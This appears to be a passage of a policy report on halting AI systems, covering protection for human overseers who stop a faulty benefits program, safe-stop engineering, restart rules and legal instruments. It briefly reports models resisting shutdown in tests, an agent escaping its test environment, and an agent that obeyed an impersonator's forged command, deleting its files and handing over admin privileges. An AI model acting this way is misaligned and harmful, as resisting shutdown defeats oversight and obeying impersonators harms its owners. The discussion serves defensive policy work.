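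Htin argues that the driver's distraction was a predictable result of asking someone to watch a machine that rarely needs intervention, and that the charge against her diverted attention from the system's design. This argument is persuasive about Uber's responsibility, but it doesn't fully excuse the driver. Many people's attention would drift during such a task, but she could still have chosen not to watch television. A better rule would blame an overseer for failing to do what she reasonably could, and blame the company if it relied on vigilance that few people could sustain.

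Courts may find this distinction hard to apply because they already know the outcome. Htin discusses the Learned Hand formula, an American test under which a person is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the benefits officer thinks there is a 10% chance of a fault. On the earlier figures, a one-day halt prevents 80 errors if there is a fault and adds 15 if there is not. On average it would prevent 8 and add 13.5, so she should leave the program running. But on one such day in ten there will be a fault, and a court that examines only that day will see a warning she ignored.

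Overseers can also face blame whichever choice they make. Htin describes social workers who use predictive tools in child welfare and housing. People accuse them of ignoring the data if they override the tool and a tragedy follows, and of enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

It might seem fair to let the two kinds of blame balance each other, but this would distort the officer's decision. Let N be how much she minds the blame for a needless one-day halt, and M how much she minds the blame for a missed one, both measured in wrong decisions. She will then halt when the chance of a fault exceeds

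(15 + N) / (95 + N + M)

| Blame for a needless halt (N) | Blame for a missed halt (M) | Chance of a fault at which she halts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% |
| 65 | 0 | 50% |
| 65 | 65 | 36% |
| 300 | 300 | 45% |
| 0 | 300 | 4% |

Equal blame pushes her threshold toward 50%, so she still waits too long. To keep it at 16%, the blame for a missed halt would have to be about 5.3 times the blame for a needless one, because a missed halt does about 5.3 times as much damage. The last row shows the risk if a legislature forbids any penalty for halting but leaves overseers liable for every fault they miss. An officer who halts at 4% will make about 25 needless halts for each useful one at that threshold. She should therefore have protection against both kinds of blame, at least for honest mistakes.

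California's AB 2575 would have dealt with part of this problem. Under the version that the California Legislature analysed, a company that had developed, modified or used an AI system could not defend itself by arguing that a health worker had failed to override the output. A patient could then have held the company responsible for its system, and the company would have gained less from blaming the worker. The veto stopped this provision too. The federal bill has no equivalent, so a doctor might still be sued for accepting an AI system's bad advice or for rejecting its good advice.

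### Mistaken, careless and malicious halts

Protection has to cover mistaken halts, because most of the halts the benefits officer makes at exactly her 16% threshold will prove needless. The federal bill handles this well for overrides, since it protects those that the professional judged appropriate at the time. The offshore rule is less clear because it gives workers authority when a danger "exists", so an operator might argue that a worker who misread a faulty gauge had no authority to stop.

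Careless halts are harder to deal with. Suppose the officer halts the program because its refusal rate appears to have doubled, but she hasn't noticed that the screen shows last year's figures. The agency should surely be able to respond. But if carelessness removes her protection, managers have a reason to call every needless halt careless. Suppose officers make 60 halts at the threshold, of which 50 are needless and only two are careless. If tribunals correctly identify those two but wrongly find carelessness in 10% of the other 48, they will punish about five careful officers along with the two careless ones. Other officers will hear about this and wait longer before halting a program.

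The law should therefore protect an officer who halts a system through ordinary carelessness from dismissal and loss of pay, but let the agency require more training. If her records show repeated poor judgment, an independent reviewer could allow the agency to move her to another job at the same pay. She might still see the move as a penalty, but leaving her in charge would harm claimants.

Claims by people outside the agency need a separate rule. The federal bill would leave a health professional open to malpractice and negligence claims over an override. This is defensible when a doctor's decision affects one patient, who may have no other way to recover his losses, but a halt affects far more people. If a two-day halt delays 1,000 payments and each claimant loses £50 in late fees, the total is £50,000, which could ruin an officer on an ordinary salary. The agency should pay any compensation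 the law requires, since it chose to depend on the program and can insure against the cost.

A malicious halt deserves no protection. An officer who stops the program to win a pay dispute, knowing of no possible fault, is using claimants as leverage. But the agency should have to prove malice with clear evidence, because managers may be quick to see it in a halt that embarrasses them. Mixed motives will also be common. An officer in a pay dispute may notice a real fault and welcome a reason to halt. She should keep her protection if she genuinely suspected the fault, since the halt benefits claimants whatever her other motives.

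## Stopping a system safely and deciding when it restarts

An officer who can't lose her job for halting the benefits program still needs a safe way to halt it, and somebody has to decide when it restarts. Engineers worked out much of how to handle stops and restarts for factory machines, where cutting the power at the wrong moment can injure people.

### Instant and controlled stops

Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three categories of stop in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on so that the motors can brake the machine, then cuts the power once the machine has stopped. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

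Cutting the power at once doesn't rely on the machine's controls, which may be what has failed. But a heavy saw blade can keep spinning for some time without power, even though its motor could have stopped it in seconds. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*, a guide for machine builders, puts emergency stops in category 1, so pressing a red button doesn't necessarily cut the power instantly.

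The agency has a similar choice. If an engineer shuts off the benefits program immediately, the program may have recorded a refusal without sending the letter that explains how to appeal. Letting it finish the current claim and save its records first avoids this, but may allow one more wrong decision, since it decides about one claim a minute. An AI agent that is deleting records could destroy thousands in that minute, so it is better to cut it off at once and deal with the damage afterwards.

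### When stopping causes the harm

Operators cannot safely shut down a chemical plant all at once. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, as Perez explains, so closing a valve at the wrong moment can start a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Operators therefore follow a shutdown sequence designed in advance. If they do not respond to an alarm and the pressure passes a set limit, sensors and shutdown valves automatically bring the plant to a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system causes no further harm. Engineers commonly design this layer so that a loss of power also moves the plant toward the safe state. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection.

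People can still misread the signal that should start the shutdown. In 2014, alarms sounded at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, but staff blamed the high pressure on a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The actual cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

A system can also become dangerous after it has stopped. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* describes how, on the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. Railway rules required the hand brakes alone to hold the train, and a test to confirm that they could. The engineer applied seven hand brakes but ran the test with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the train did not move and the hand brakes seemed sufficient. The Board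 later concluded that the train had needed at least 17 hand brakes, and possibly as many as 26.

The engineer left one locomotive running, and its compressor supplied air to the brakes. Soon afterwards the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The railway employee who met them had no background in operating locomotives. With the engine off, air slowly leaked out of the brakes. A sharp drop in pressure would have applied the brakes on every car, but the pressure fell by only about one pound per square inch a minute, too slowly to trigger them. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed near the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

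Shutting off a burning engine was reasonable, but it led to disaster because the engine was also helping to hold the train. The people who shut it off apparently didn't realise this. A proper test of the hand brakes would have released the air brakes and shown that the hand brakes were too weak. Designers should test a safe state the same way, without any support that somebody might later switch off.

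Canada's transport regulator responded with rules for leaving a stopped train. For example, railways had to keep unauthorised people out of the cabs of unattended locomotives, and could no longer leave loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on a main track with a locomotive attached.

### Pending claims and the people who decide them

The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define the term, so the agency must work out what a safe state is for its claimants. It should start with the systems connected to the program. For example, if a payments system collects the program's decisions every night and finds no new file because the program has been halted, it may pay nobody, or pay yesterday's claimants again.

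Railways had a similar problem, because a train that stops endangers the one behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rails to warn the next driver. The benefits officer can send a message instead, but somebody must decide beforehand who should get it and what they should do.

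The agency must then deal with decisions the program has made but not yet sent. If the officer suspects wrongful refusals, the agency should send the approved payments as usual but hold back the refusals until a caseworker has checked them.

Undecided claims are harder to handle. If the agency has kept only ten caseworkers, the backlog grows by 375 claims a day. The caseworkers should start with people who have no other income. If a fifth of claims are that urgent, eight of the ten can decide them all on the day they arrive.

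The agency could make provisional payments to everyone else. On the earlier figures, about 70% of claimants are entitled to the benefit, so each day's provisional payments would go to about 263 entitled people who would otherwise have to wait, and about 112 people who are not entitled. The agency could recover the overpayments later, although this would be hard on people who had already spent the money.

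If an update introduced the fault, it would be better to go back to the previous version of the program. That would restore the 1% error rate without creating a backlog. It would not work if the legislature had changed the benefit rules since that version, because the old program would apply the old rules.

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to keep essential services running at a defined minimum level during an AI interruption, and finds no such duty in existing law. This seems a good idea for benefits agencies too, and deciding urgent claims within a day would be a reasonable minimum. The agency would have to pay for this in advance by employing more caseworkers than it needs on a normal day.

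A business that relies on another company's model can also suddenly lose access to it. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes security executives who advise firms to list the models their important work depends on and arrange alternatives. One thinks smaller companies are especially exposed because many are likely to depend on the same few models.

### Why an AI agent is hard to stop completely

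Suppose the agency also uses an AI agent that requests missing documents, updates records and schedules payments. The agent has a model, a program that carries out the model's requests, and accounts that give the program access to other services. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email only produces a request. The email goes out if the program carries out that request and has access to an email account. The agency can therefore stop the agent by ordinary means, such as closing an account or shutting down the program, whatever the model produces.

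But work that the agent has already started may continue. Suppose it schedules a payment on Monday for Friday, and the officer revokes its access to the agency's bank account on Tuesday. The agent can't schedule more payments, but the bank has already accepted Monday's instruction and will pay on Friday. If she also shuts down the program, a timer on another server may start a new copy on Wednesday. To halt the agent completely, she needs a record of every instruction it has sent, so that somebody can cancel those still pending, and the agent should not be able to alter that record.

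The table adapts Perez's list of the places where someone can stop an agent.

| Where the stop acts | What it stops | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model and its servers | New output from the model | Instructions that the program has already received | Model provider |
| Access to tools and accounts | Further use of that tool or account | Tasks the service has already accepted, and work through other tools | Deployer |
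| The program's server | The program running there | Copies of the program elsewhere | Deployer or cloud company |
| The processors | Computing on those chips | Computing on other chips, and tasks already sent | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Everything at that site | Copies elsewhere, and tasks already sent | Utility or data centre |

The stops further down the table are not necessarily better. Cutting the power may damage the logs that investigators need, and it does not cancel the payment scheduled for Friday.

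The same kind of stop can also be narrow or broad. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that an operator can block one network address or many, and disconnect one chip or a whole data centre (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). Broader stops tend to disrupt more people uninvolved in the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider may only need to restrict the criminal's access. If an agent has escaped from its test environment without its developer noticing, several companies may have to coordinate broader stops.

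Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that before ordering a stop, officials should ask where the incident is coming from and which measure would end it with the least disruption. Officials also need to know who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. These are the right questions, but officials can't always wait for the answers. Hugging Face had to stop the July 2026 attack before anyone knew where it came from. A company under attack should therefore be free to cut off its own systems at once, but a halt that affects many other users should usually wait until someone has identified the source.

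Coordination among companies can be fragile. When the Conficker computer worm spread from late 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers formed a voluntary group to contain it. Perez cites a participant who said the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have left. He finds no law that requires the companies behind a single AI agent to cooperate in stopping it.

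Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so a stop must rely on controls outside the agent's reach and never on its cooperation.

Few organisations seem to have tested such controls. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79% said they had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks may benefit from alarming results, but the finding would be worrying even if the true figure were half as high.

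An agent is easier to stop in time if its actions don't take effect immediately. Perez suggests that the law require a delay before certain actions become final, for example by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. In the example, the officer can still cancel the payment on Tuesday only because the bank won't send it until Friday. Perez would limit such delays to actions harmful enough to justify them, and make exceptions where waiting would be dangerous. For physical equipment such as an oven, he proposes a marked manual control that works without a password, since the only person in the kitchen may be a child.

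### From grounding to return

Aviation has a clear example of what should follow a halt. In March 2019, after fatal crashes at Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before they had established the cause. China acted on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. The FAA's emergency order took effect immediately, but it kept the stop controlled by letting aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing".

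The fault involved flight-control software and how it interacted with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process, so replacing a part would not have fixed it. The aircraft needed changed software, new pilot training and a fresh review by regulators before it could return. The FAA lifted the ban in November 2020, 20 months after imposing it, and required each aircraft to have the listed corrections "before further flight".

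The grounding order set no end date. The aircraft could return once there was evidence that the danger was gone, even if the accident investigation was unfinished. The FAA took the same approach to the Boeing 787 in 2013, after two battery incidents. Airlines could fly the 787 again once they had modified its battery system by an approved method.

The FAA, which had certified the 737 MAX, was the last major aviation regulator to ground it. A body that has approved a system may be slow to accept that the approval was a mistake, which is a reason to let someone else halt the system or review its return to service.

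The benefits agency could follow the same steps on a smaller scale. Suppose its engineers find and fix the code that misreads payslips. The agency then tests the program on 50 recent claims whose right answers it knows, and restarts the program only if it gets no more than two wrong. A program that still had a 20% error rate would pass about once in 800 attempts, while one with its normal 1% error rate would pass about 99% of the time.

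But a half-repaired program with a 5% error rate would pass this test slightly more often than not. The test could also easily miss the original fault, because if 1% of claimants are paid weekly, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 claims comes from one of them. The agency should therefore also test the program on past claims from people paid weekly.

It should then restart the program gradually, much as the US government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again in June 2026 before restoring access for everyone. If the program decides only 50 claims on its first day back and still gets 5% of them wrong, it will make two or three mistakes instead of 25.

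Repairing the program does not help the people it has already refused. If it ran for two days with a 20% error rate, about 200 of its 1,000 decisions were wrong, and nobody yet knows which. Ten caseworkers would need eight days to decide all 1,000 again, even if they did nothing else. They could start with the claims that the repaired program decides differently.

### When a court finds a halt too broad

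A halt can also be too broad. After the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, a federal district court blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The court objected that the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

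The department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt and awarded more than $500,000 in fees, but an appeals court reversed this because the injunction had covered only the first order. So the companies that sued, which supplied vessels and other services to offshore drillers, won their case without ending the halt. Some scholars would fix this with better procedures within agencies, while others would change how courts review agencies. One simple safeguard would be to require new evidence before an agency can reissue an order that a court has blocked.

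The halt also did lasting economic harm. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez also cites an article's estimates that about 60,000 jobs were lost and deepwater permits fell by about 71%. The moratorium may not have caused all of this, since a major oil spill would probably have made regulators and companies more cautious anyway.

Grounding every 737 MAX was easier to justify than halting every deepwater rig, because the aircraft shared a design and so could all have the same fault, while the rigs had different equipment and crews. A regulator that halted the same faulty benefits program at all 30 agencies would be in a position like the FAA's. If it halted every provider's benefits programs because one had failed, it would be open to the objection the district court made in *Hornbeck*.

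### Who decides when to restart

The simplest rule is that a halt expires automatically. Under the US Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue an emergency order lasting up to 60 days if going to court isn't practicable. Perez proposes that emergency orders to the companies behind AI infrastructure also expire after a short period, unless the government shows again that they are necessary. He would also require each order to specify the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they have been met. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies neither and sets no time limit.

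A time limit prevents a halt from continuing just because nobody gets round to ending it. But the limit may pass before anyone fixes the fault, and a day of running the faulty program adds about five times as many errors as a day of needless halt. Under the 1898 railway rules, by contrast, a driver who ran over one of the explosive charges had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the lack of any further signal as a sign of danger.

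An automatic restart works well when a machine can check that the danger has passed. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes robots that make a category 2 stop when a worker comes too close and can resume by themselves once sensors confirm that nobody is in the area. The benefits agency has no sensor to confirm that its program is deciding claims correctly.

A second rule would keep the program halted until the officer who stopped it agrees to a restart. A mechanic with his arm inside a machine should decide when it restarts, and the officer may also know something that her managers have overlooked. But she may be on holiday or reluctant to admit that the halt was unnecessary. If she is in a pay dispute, she could withhold her consent to gain leverage.

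The third possibility is to let an independent reviewer decide, someone who didn't order the halt and has no monthly target to meet. The reviewer can take account of what the engineers found. Suppose the officer thought there was a 30% chance of a fault when she halted the program, and the engineers had an 80% chance of finding a fault if there was one. If they find nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 8%, which is below the 16% threshold for halting, so the program should restart. If she had put the chance at 50%, it would fall only to about 17%, and the engineers should keep looking. The drawback is that an independent reviewer takes time to find and may not know much about benefits.

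A combination would probably work best. The officer's halt could last two working days and end sooner if she agrees and the engineers have found no fault. Only an independent reviewer could extend it. If the engineers do find a fault, the halt should last until the repaired program has passed its tests. The agency would need to name the reviewer in advance, because two days is too short to argue about who it should be.

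### False alarms, sabotage and forged commands

Railways have long dealt with people who stop trains for no good reason. Perez reports that the British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes per use.

Engineers have made false alarms on trains less disruptive. On current trains, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform. This also makes real emergencies safer, since passengers can get off more easily at a platform. But passengers need to know that their alarm has worked. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and about 13 climbed out onto the track. If the benefits officer's button starts a delayed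 or gradual stop, her screen should show at once that the stop is under way. Otherwise she may do something more drastic, such as pulling out cables.

Attackers may also interfere with the stop. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, that was designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. If the benefits program had a remote stop, an attacker could similarly disable it before causing a fault, or use it to stop payments just before a holiday.

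An AI agent may also obey a forged command to stop. Perez describes a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of the agent's owner. On his instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. The deletion and the transfer did more damage than the shutdown. A stop command should therefore only stop the agent, and deleting files or transferring privileges should require separate permission.

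Perez argues that a mechanism outside the agent should check who sent a stop command and whether that person has the authority to give it. These checks take time, and too many of them will cause missed halts. The agency could let one authenticated officer halt the program but require two people to restart it, because a wrongful restart does more harm per day than a needless halt, at least while caseworkers can take over. A system that is dangerous to stop, such as a chemical plant, might need stricter checks on the halt as well.

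### Penalties for misuse and the promise of no penalty

In 1933, the alarm handle on the London Underground carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use. It is still an offence there to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", and more serious conduct can lead to prosecution for endangering people. These penalties don't apply to a passenger who pulls the alarm after smelling smoke, even if the source turns out to be harmless, because reasonable cause depends on what she knew at the time.

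A promise not to penalise the benefits officer for halting the program can coexist with a penalty for misuse. The promise should cover every halt she makes because she suspects a fault, including those that prove needless. The penalty should apply to anyone who halts the program without suspecting a fault, or who forges a command to halt it.

"Without reasonable cause" would be too broad a test for the officer, however, because it could cover ordinary carelessness. The law should punish only officers who knew they had no reason to halt. Deciding when to halt is part of the officer's job, so she will make more honest mistakes than a passenger, who rarely has to decide whether to pull an alarm.

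A court or independent tribunal should impose the penalty, because her employer has an interest in seeing a costly halt as misuse. This would also let the agency keep its own promise for every honest halt. The 1933 handle mentioned only the penalty, but the notice beside her button could then say both that nobody will penalise her for an honest mistake and that a deliberate false alarm is an offence.

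## Choosing between statute, constitution, contract and company charter

A notice beside the officer's button can promise that nobody will penalise her for an honest mistake, but she can rely on that promise only if it is backed by a statute, a constitution, a contract or the company's own rules. These differ in whom they bind, who can repeal them, who can enforce them and how quickly they take effect.

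| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can repeal it | Who can enforce it | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed | The legislature, usually by an ordinary majority | Regulators, and anyone whom the statute allows to sue | Slow to pass, but can take effect the moment the officer halts |
| Constitution | Mainly the state | A special majority, often over several years | Courts | Very slow to pass, and usually needs a lawsuit or a further statute |
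| Contract | Only the parties | The parties, by agreement | The parties | The parties can sign within weeks and set their own time limits |
| Company charter or policy | The company and its staff | Directors and shareholders for a charter, often management alone for a policy | Mostly the company itself | At once, if the company is willing |

### Statute

A statute can bind people who never agreed to it. Perez cites an 1893 law in which Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed. A railroad could have fitted its own cars voluntarily, but its trains often included cars from other railroads. A single statute could similarly require the agency to obey the officer's halt and the provider to supply a working stop. It could also void the officer's dismissal and bar a tenant from suing her over late rent.

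However, the next legislature can repeal all of this by an ordinary majority. It can also weaken the law without repealing it, as the EU did when it postponed the duties for high-risk systems before they applied. Rules that officials make under a statute are even easier to undo. Rozenshtein (2026) recalls in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Biden administration briefly put export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. President Trump rescinded the rule after he returned to office.

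Support for a law may also fade once people forget the incident that prompted it. After the AI incidents of summer 2026, half of American adults said AI development should be paused, according to a poll cited by Frazier. Even so, a statute lasts longer than an official's decision. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that Congress should legislate on halts because a statute would also bind the next administration.

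### What a constitution adds and costs

Putting a right in a constitution entrenches it, so an ordinary majority can't repeal it. In many countries, courts can also strike down a statute that conflicts with it. A government embarrassed when an officer halted an AI system could not use its next budget to abolish the officer's right to do so. But the two most relevant constitutional texts, from Chile and Greece, do not grant anyone a right to halt an AI system.

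Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that scientific and technological development serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. The amendment specifically requires the legislature to protect brain activity and information derived from it. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court relied on the amendment when it ordered Emotiv, which sells headsets that record brain signals, to delete the data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. A constitutional right can therefore lead to an enforceable order against a private company. But Girardi had to go to court to get the order, which covered only his own data. The amendment gives no authority to an employee who thinks the headset is faulty and wants to stop the whole service.

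Greece is debating a broader clause. In the English wording given by Associated Press' *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* (2026), AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", with its risks mitigated and its advantages realised. The government's lead lawmaker on the revision described the changes as a long-term guardrail. A claimant might cite the clause in a lawsuit over wrongful refusals, but it does not specify who may stop a program or when. It would probably influence how judges read other laws more than it would help an officer in daily work.

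Another proposal in the same package is closer to what the officer needs. Newsbeast's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* lists a proposal to protect journalists against their own employers, so the drafters evidently thought a constitution could protect a person from retaliation at work, though they did not extend the idea to people who oversee AI. A further proposal would compensate owners when the state restricts the use of their property without expropriating it. It seems to be mainly about land, but if courts applied it to software, a regulator might have to pay a company whose program it had halted.

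The Greek debate also shows how hard it is to entrench anything. Proto Thema's *Με ευρύτερη πλειοψηφία από 158 έως 161 εγκρίθηκαν οι προτάσεις της ΝΔ* explains that the current Parliament chooses which articles to revise, and the next one, after an election, settles their content. A change needs at least 180 of 300 votes in one Parliament and 151 in the other. In the current Parliament's second vote, on 16 September, 161 members supported the AI clause, 95 opposed it and 37 voted "present". None of the proposals reached 180 that day, according to LiFO's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). The AI clause will therefore need 180 votes in the next Parliament.

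The clause would have reached 180 votes if 19 of the 37 who voted "present" had supported it. But PASOK, the main opposition party, had reason to withhold votes even from proposals it liked, because if a proposal got 180 votes now, the next majority could decide its wording alone with 151.

Entrenchment also makes mistakes hard to correct. Greece must wait five years after one constitutional revision before making another. Suppose it had entrenched a two-day limit on the officer's halt, and engineers then found that they usually needed three days to find a fault. The wrong limit would apply to claimants for at least five years, whereas a legislature could change a statute in months. A constitution could more sensibly state a general principle, such as that a public body must always be able to stop an automated system it uses, and leave the time limits and tests to statute.

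### What the US Constitution demands of a government halt

The US Constitution limits how the government may halt a private company's AI system. But officials first need a legal power to halt it, and in June 2026 it was unclear whether Congress had given them one. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on its export regulations when it made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Those regulations let the department send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement without the usual public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

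Whether the regulations fit depends on what the letter controlled. If it covered only the model's weights, it would not have affected ordinary customers, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when people use the model online. But releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so the letter would have affected foreign staff and might have barred some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. The letter could also have covered dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, which arguably count as controlled technology. An order against all foreign access is harder to justify, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access.

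Rozenshtein concludes that the authority was plausible but that the letter was not based on any standards, and that Congress should provide standards and a defined process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in an essay days before the letter arrived.

Even if Congress creates a clear power to halt models, the Fifth Amendment will still require due process before the government deprives a company of property. This usually means notice and a chance to respond first, but the government may act sooner in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a mine immediately if it endangered the public. Some of the inspectors' orders had been reversed on appeal, which the Court regarded as evidence that the review process worked, not that the power was too wide.

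*Hodel* supports ordering a halt first and hearing the argument afterwards, but the mining law in that case defined the dangers that justified closure and gave operators a prompt hearing. The June letter stated no specific danger, so *Hodel* would be a weaker defence for it.

Claimants have due process rights too. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their benefits. A short halt that delays decisions on new claims probably raises no such problem. But if a halt meant to protect claimants also cut off people who were already receiving money, an American agency could violate those people's rights. This is another reason to continue existing payments during a halt.

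The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation if the government takes private property for public use. A halt usually restricts how a company uses its property without taking it. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, although an owner might still win on the facts of her case. A provider whose program is off for two weeks therefore has little chance of compensation. A company could much more easily challenge an order to permanently destroy a model it had made lawfully.

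The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle to halting some AI systems than others. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, that the amendment protects computer source code. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, think that it may also protect a model's algorithms or outputs to some degree, but that this does not rule out regulation. They examined licensing and the classification of research, but their conclusion seems to apply to halts too. A regulator who halts benefits software because it misreads payslips isn't suppressing anybody's ideas, but one who halts a chatbot because she dislikes its political answers is probably violating the First Amendment.

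The government's motive can therefore matter more than the system. In March 2026, the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the government use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued, alleging that the designation punished protected speech and violated due process and administrative procedure law. On 30 July, a federal judge heard both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial, Lawfare reported. Grossi (2026) argues in *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* that this was not an ordinary purchasing dispute, because the government went beyond finding another supplier and tried to cut the company off from the wider defence industry.

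Customers can also challenge a halt. Legion LegalTech, a startup, sued over the suspension of Fable 5 on 22 June, raising statutory and constitutional objections, according to another Lawfare article. The government lifted its controls eight days later. Courts rarely reach a final decision that quickly, so a government can impose and lift a short halt before any judge decides whether it was lawful.

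None of this gives an overseer much protection. The First Amendment does not restrain private employers, and it would protect the benefits officer little even though she works for the government. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, and halting the program is one of her duties. If she can be dismissed only for cause, her agency must let her respond before it dismisses her. She can then explain why she halted the program, but this procedure does not give her the right to halt it.

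### Contract

A government that only wants to stop using a product has a simpler power. US federal contracts normally let the government terminate for convenience, which means it can end the contract in its own interest even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. For ordinary commercial purchases, the government then pays a share of the price proportional to the work done, plus reasonable costs caused by the termination, but not the profit the supplier expected from the rest of the contract.

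Suppose the benefits agency pays £100,000 a month for its program under a one-year contract, and £60,000 of this covers costs that the provider avoids if it stops supplying the program. The agency leaves after three months. Without a termination clause, it might owe the provider nine months of lost profit, or £360,000. With a clause like the federal one, it would owe only the cost of winding down, perhaps £30,000. An agency that had to pay £360,000 to leave might well keep using a program it distrusted.

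Termination for convenience is so well established that in *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963) a federal court read the clause into a contract that had left it out. The government may not use the clause in bad faith, but suppliers find bad faith hard to prove.

The stop-work order, another standard federal clause, is a better model for a two-day halt than termination, which is too drastic because the agency probably wants the program back. A contracting officer can order a supplier to stop all or part of its work for up to 90 days, then must either cancel the stop-work order or end that part of the contract. If the stoppage raised its costs, the supplier can ask for a higher price or more time.

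The agency could adapt this clause for software. Its contract could require the provider to stop the program within one minute of an authenticated order, preserve the logs and keep the previous version ready. It should also settle who pays for halted days. At a fee of £100,000 for 20 working days, a two-day halt costs the agency £10,000 for a program it isn't using. If the agency always had to pay, its managers would resent needless halts more than they already do. If the provider never got paid for halted days, it would probably charge more. A fair compromise would be for the provider to bear the cost if engineers find a fault in the program, and for the agency to bear it otherwise.

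The provider may depend on another company's model. The agency has no contract with that company, so its contract with the provider should require the provider to obtain matching rights to stop the model. If the provider ignored an order to stop, the agency could sue, but damages a year later would not restore anyone's benefits. The agency should therefore also keep its own means of stopping the program, such as cutting off the program's access to the agency's records.

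A contract between the agency and the provider gives the officer no rights, because she is not a party to it. Her manager could refuse to send the order to halt. Her employment contract could solve this by giving her authority to halt the program and forbidding the agency to penalise her for using it. A union could negotiate the same terms for all overseers and enforce them through its grievance procedure, so she would not have to sue alone. The agency could also promise to pay any damages that a court awarded against her, but it could not stop a tenant from suing her, because the tenant is not a party to these contracts.

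The advantage of contracts is that an agency can sign them now, whatever the legislature does. But an agency that does not want its staff to halt anything will not offer them a contractual right to do so.

### Company rules

Without waiting for a customer or a legislature to require it, a company can give someone authority to stop its systems. It can put the rule in its charter, which usually takes a vote of directors and shareholders to amend, or in a policy, which management can often rewrite alone.

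The safety and security committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This rule is harder to change than most because it is one of the conditions on which Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object to OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. The reorganisation made OpenAI's commercial arm a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit.

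This condition is stronger than an ordinary policy because OpenAI would risk a dispute with the attorney general if it abandoned it. But the power belongs to directors, who learn about a problem only after somebody reports it. The power also concerns the release of models and systems, so it is less clear whether the committee could stop one that customers already use. An engineer at OpenAI who wanted a halt would have to persuade the committee, and an officer at a welfare agency would have no standing to ask.

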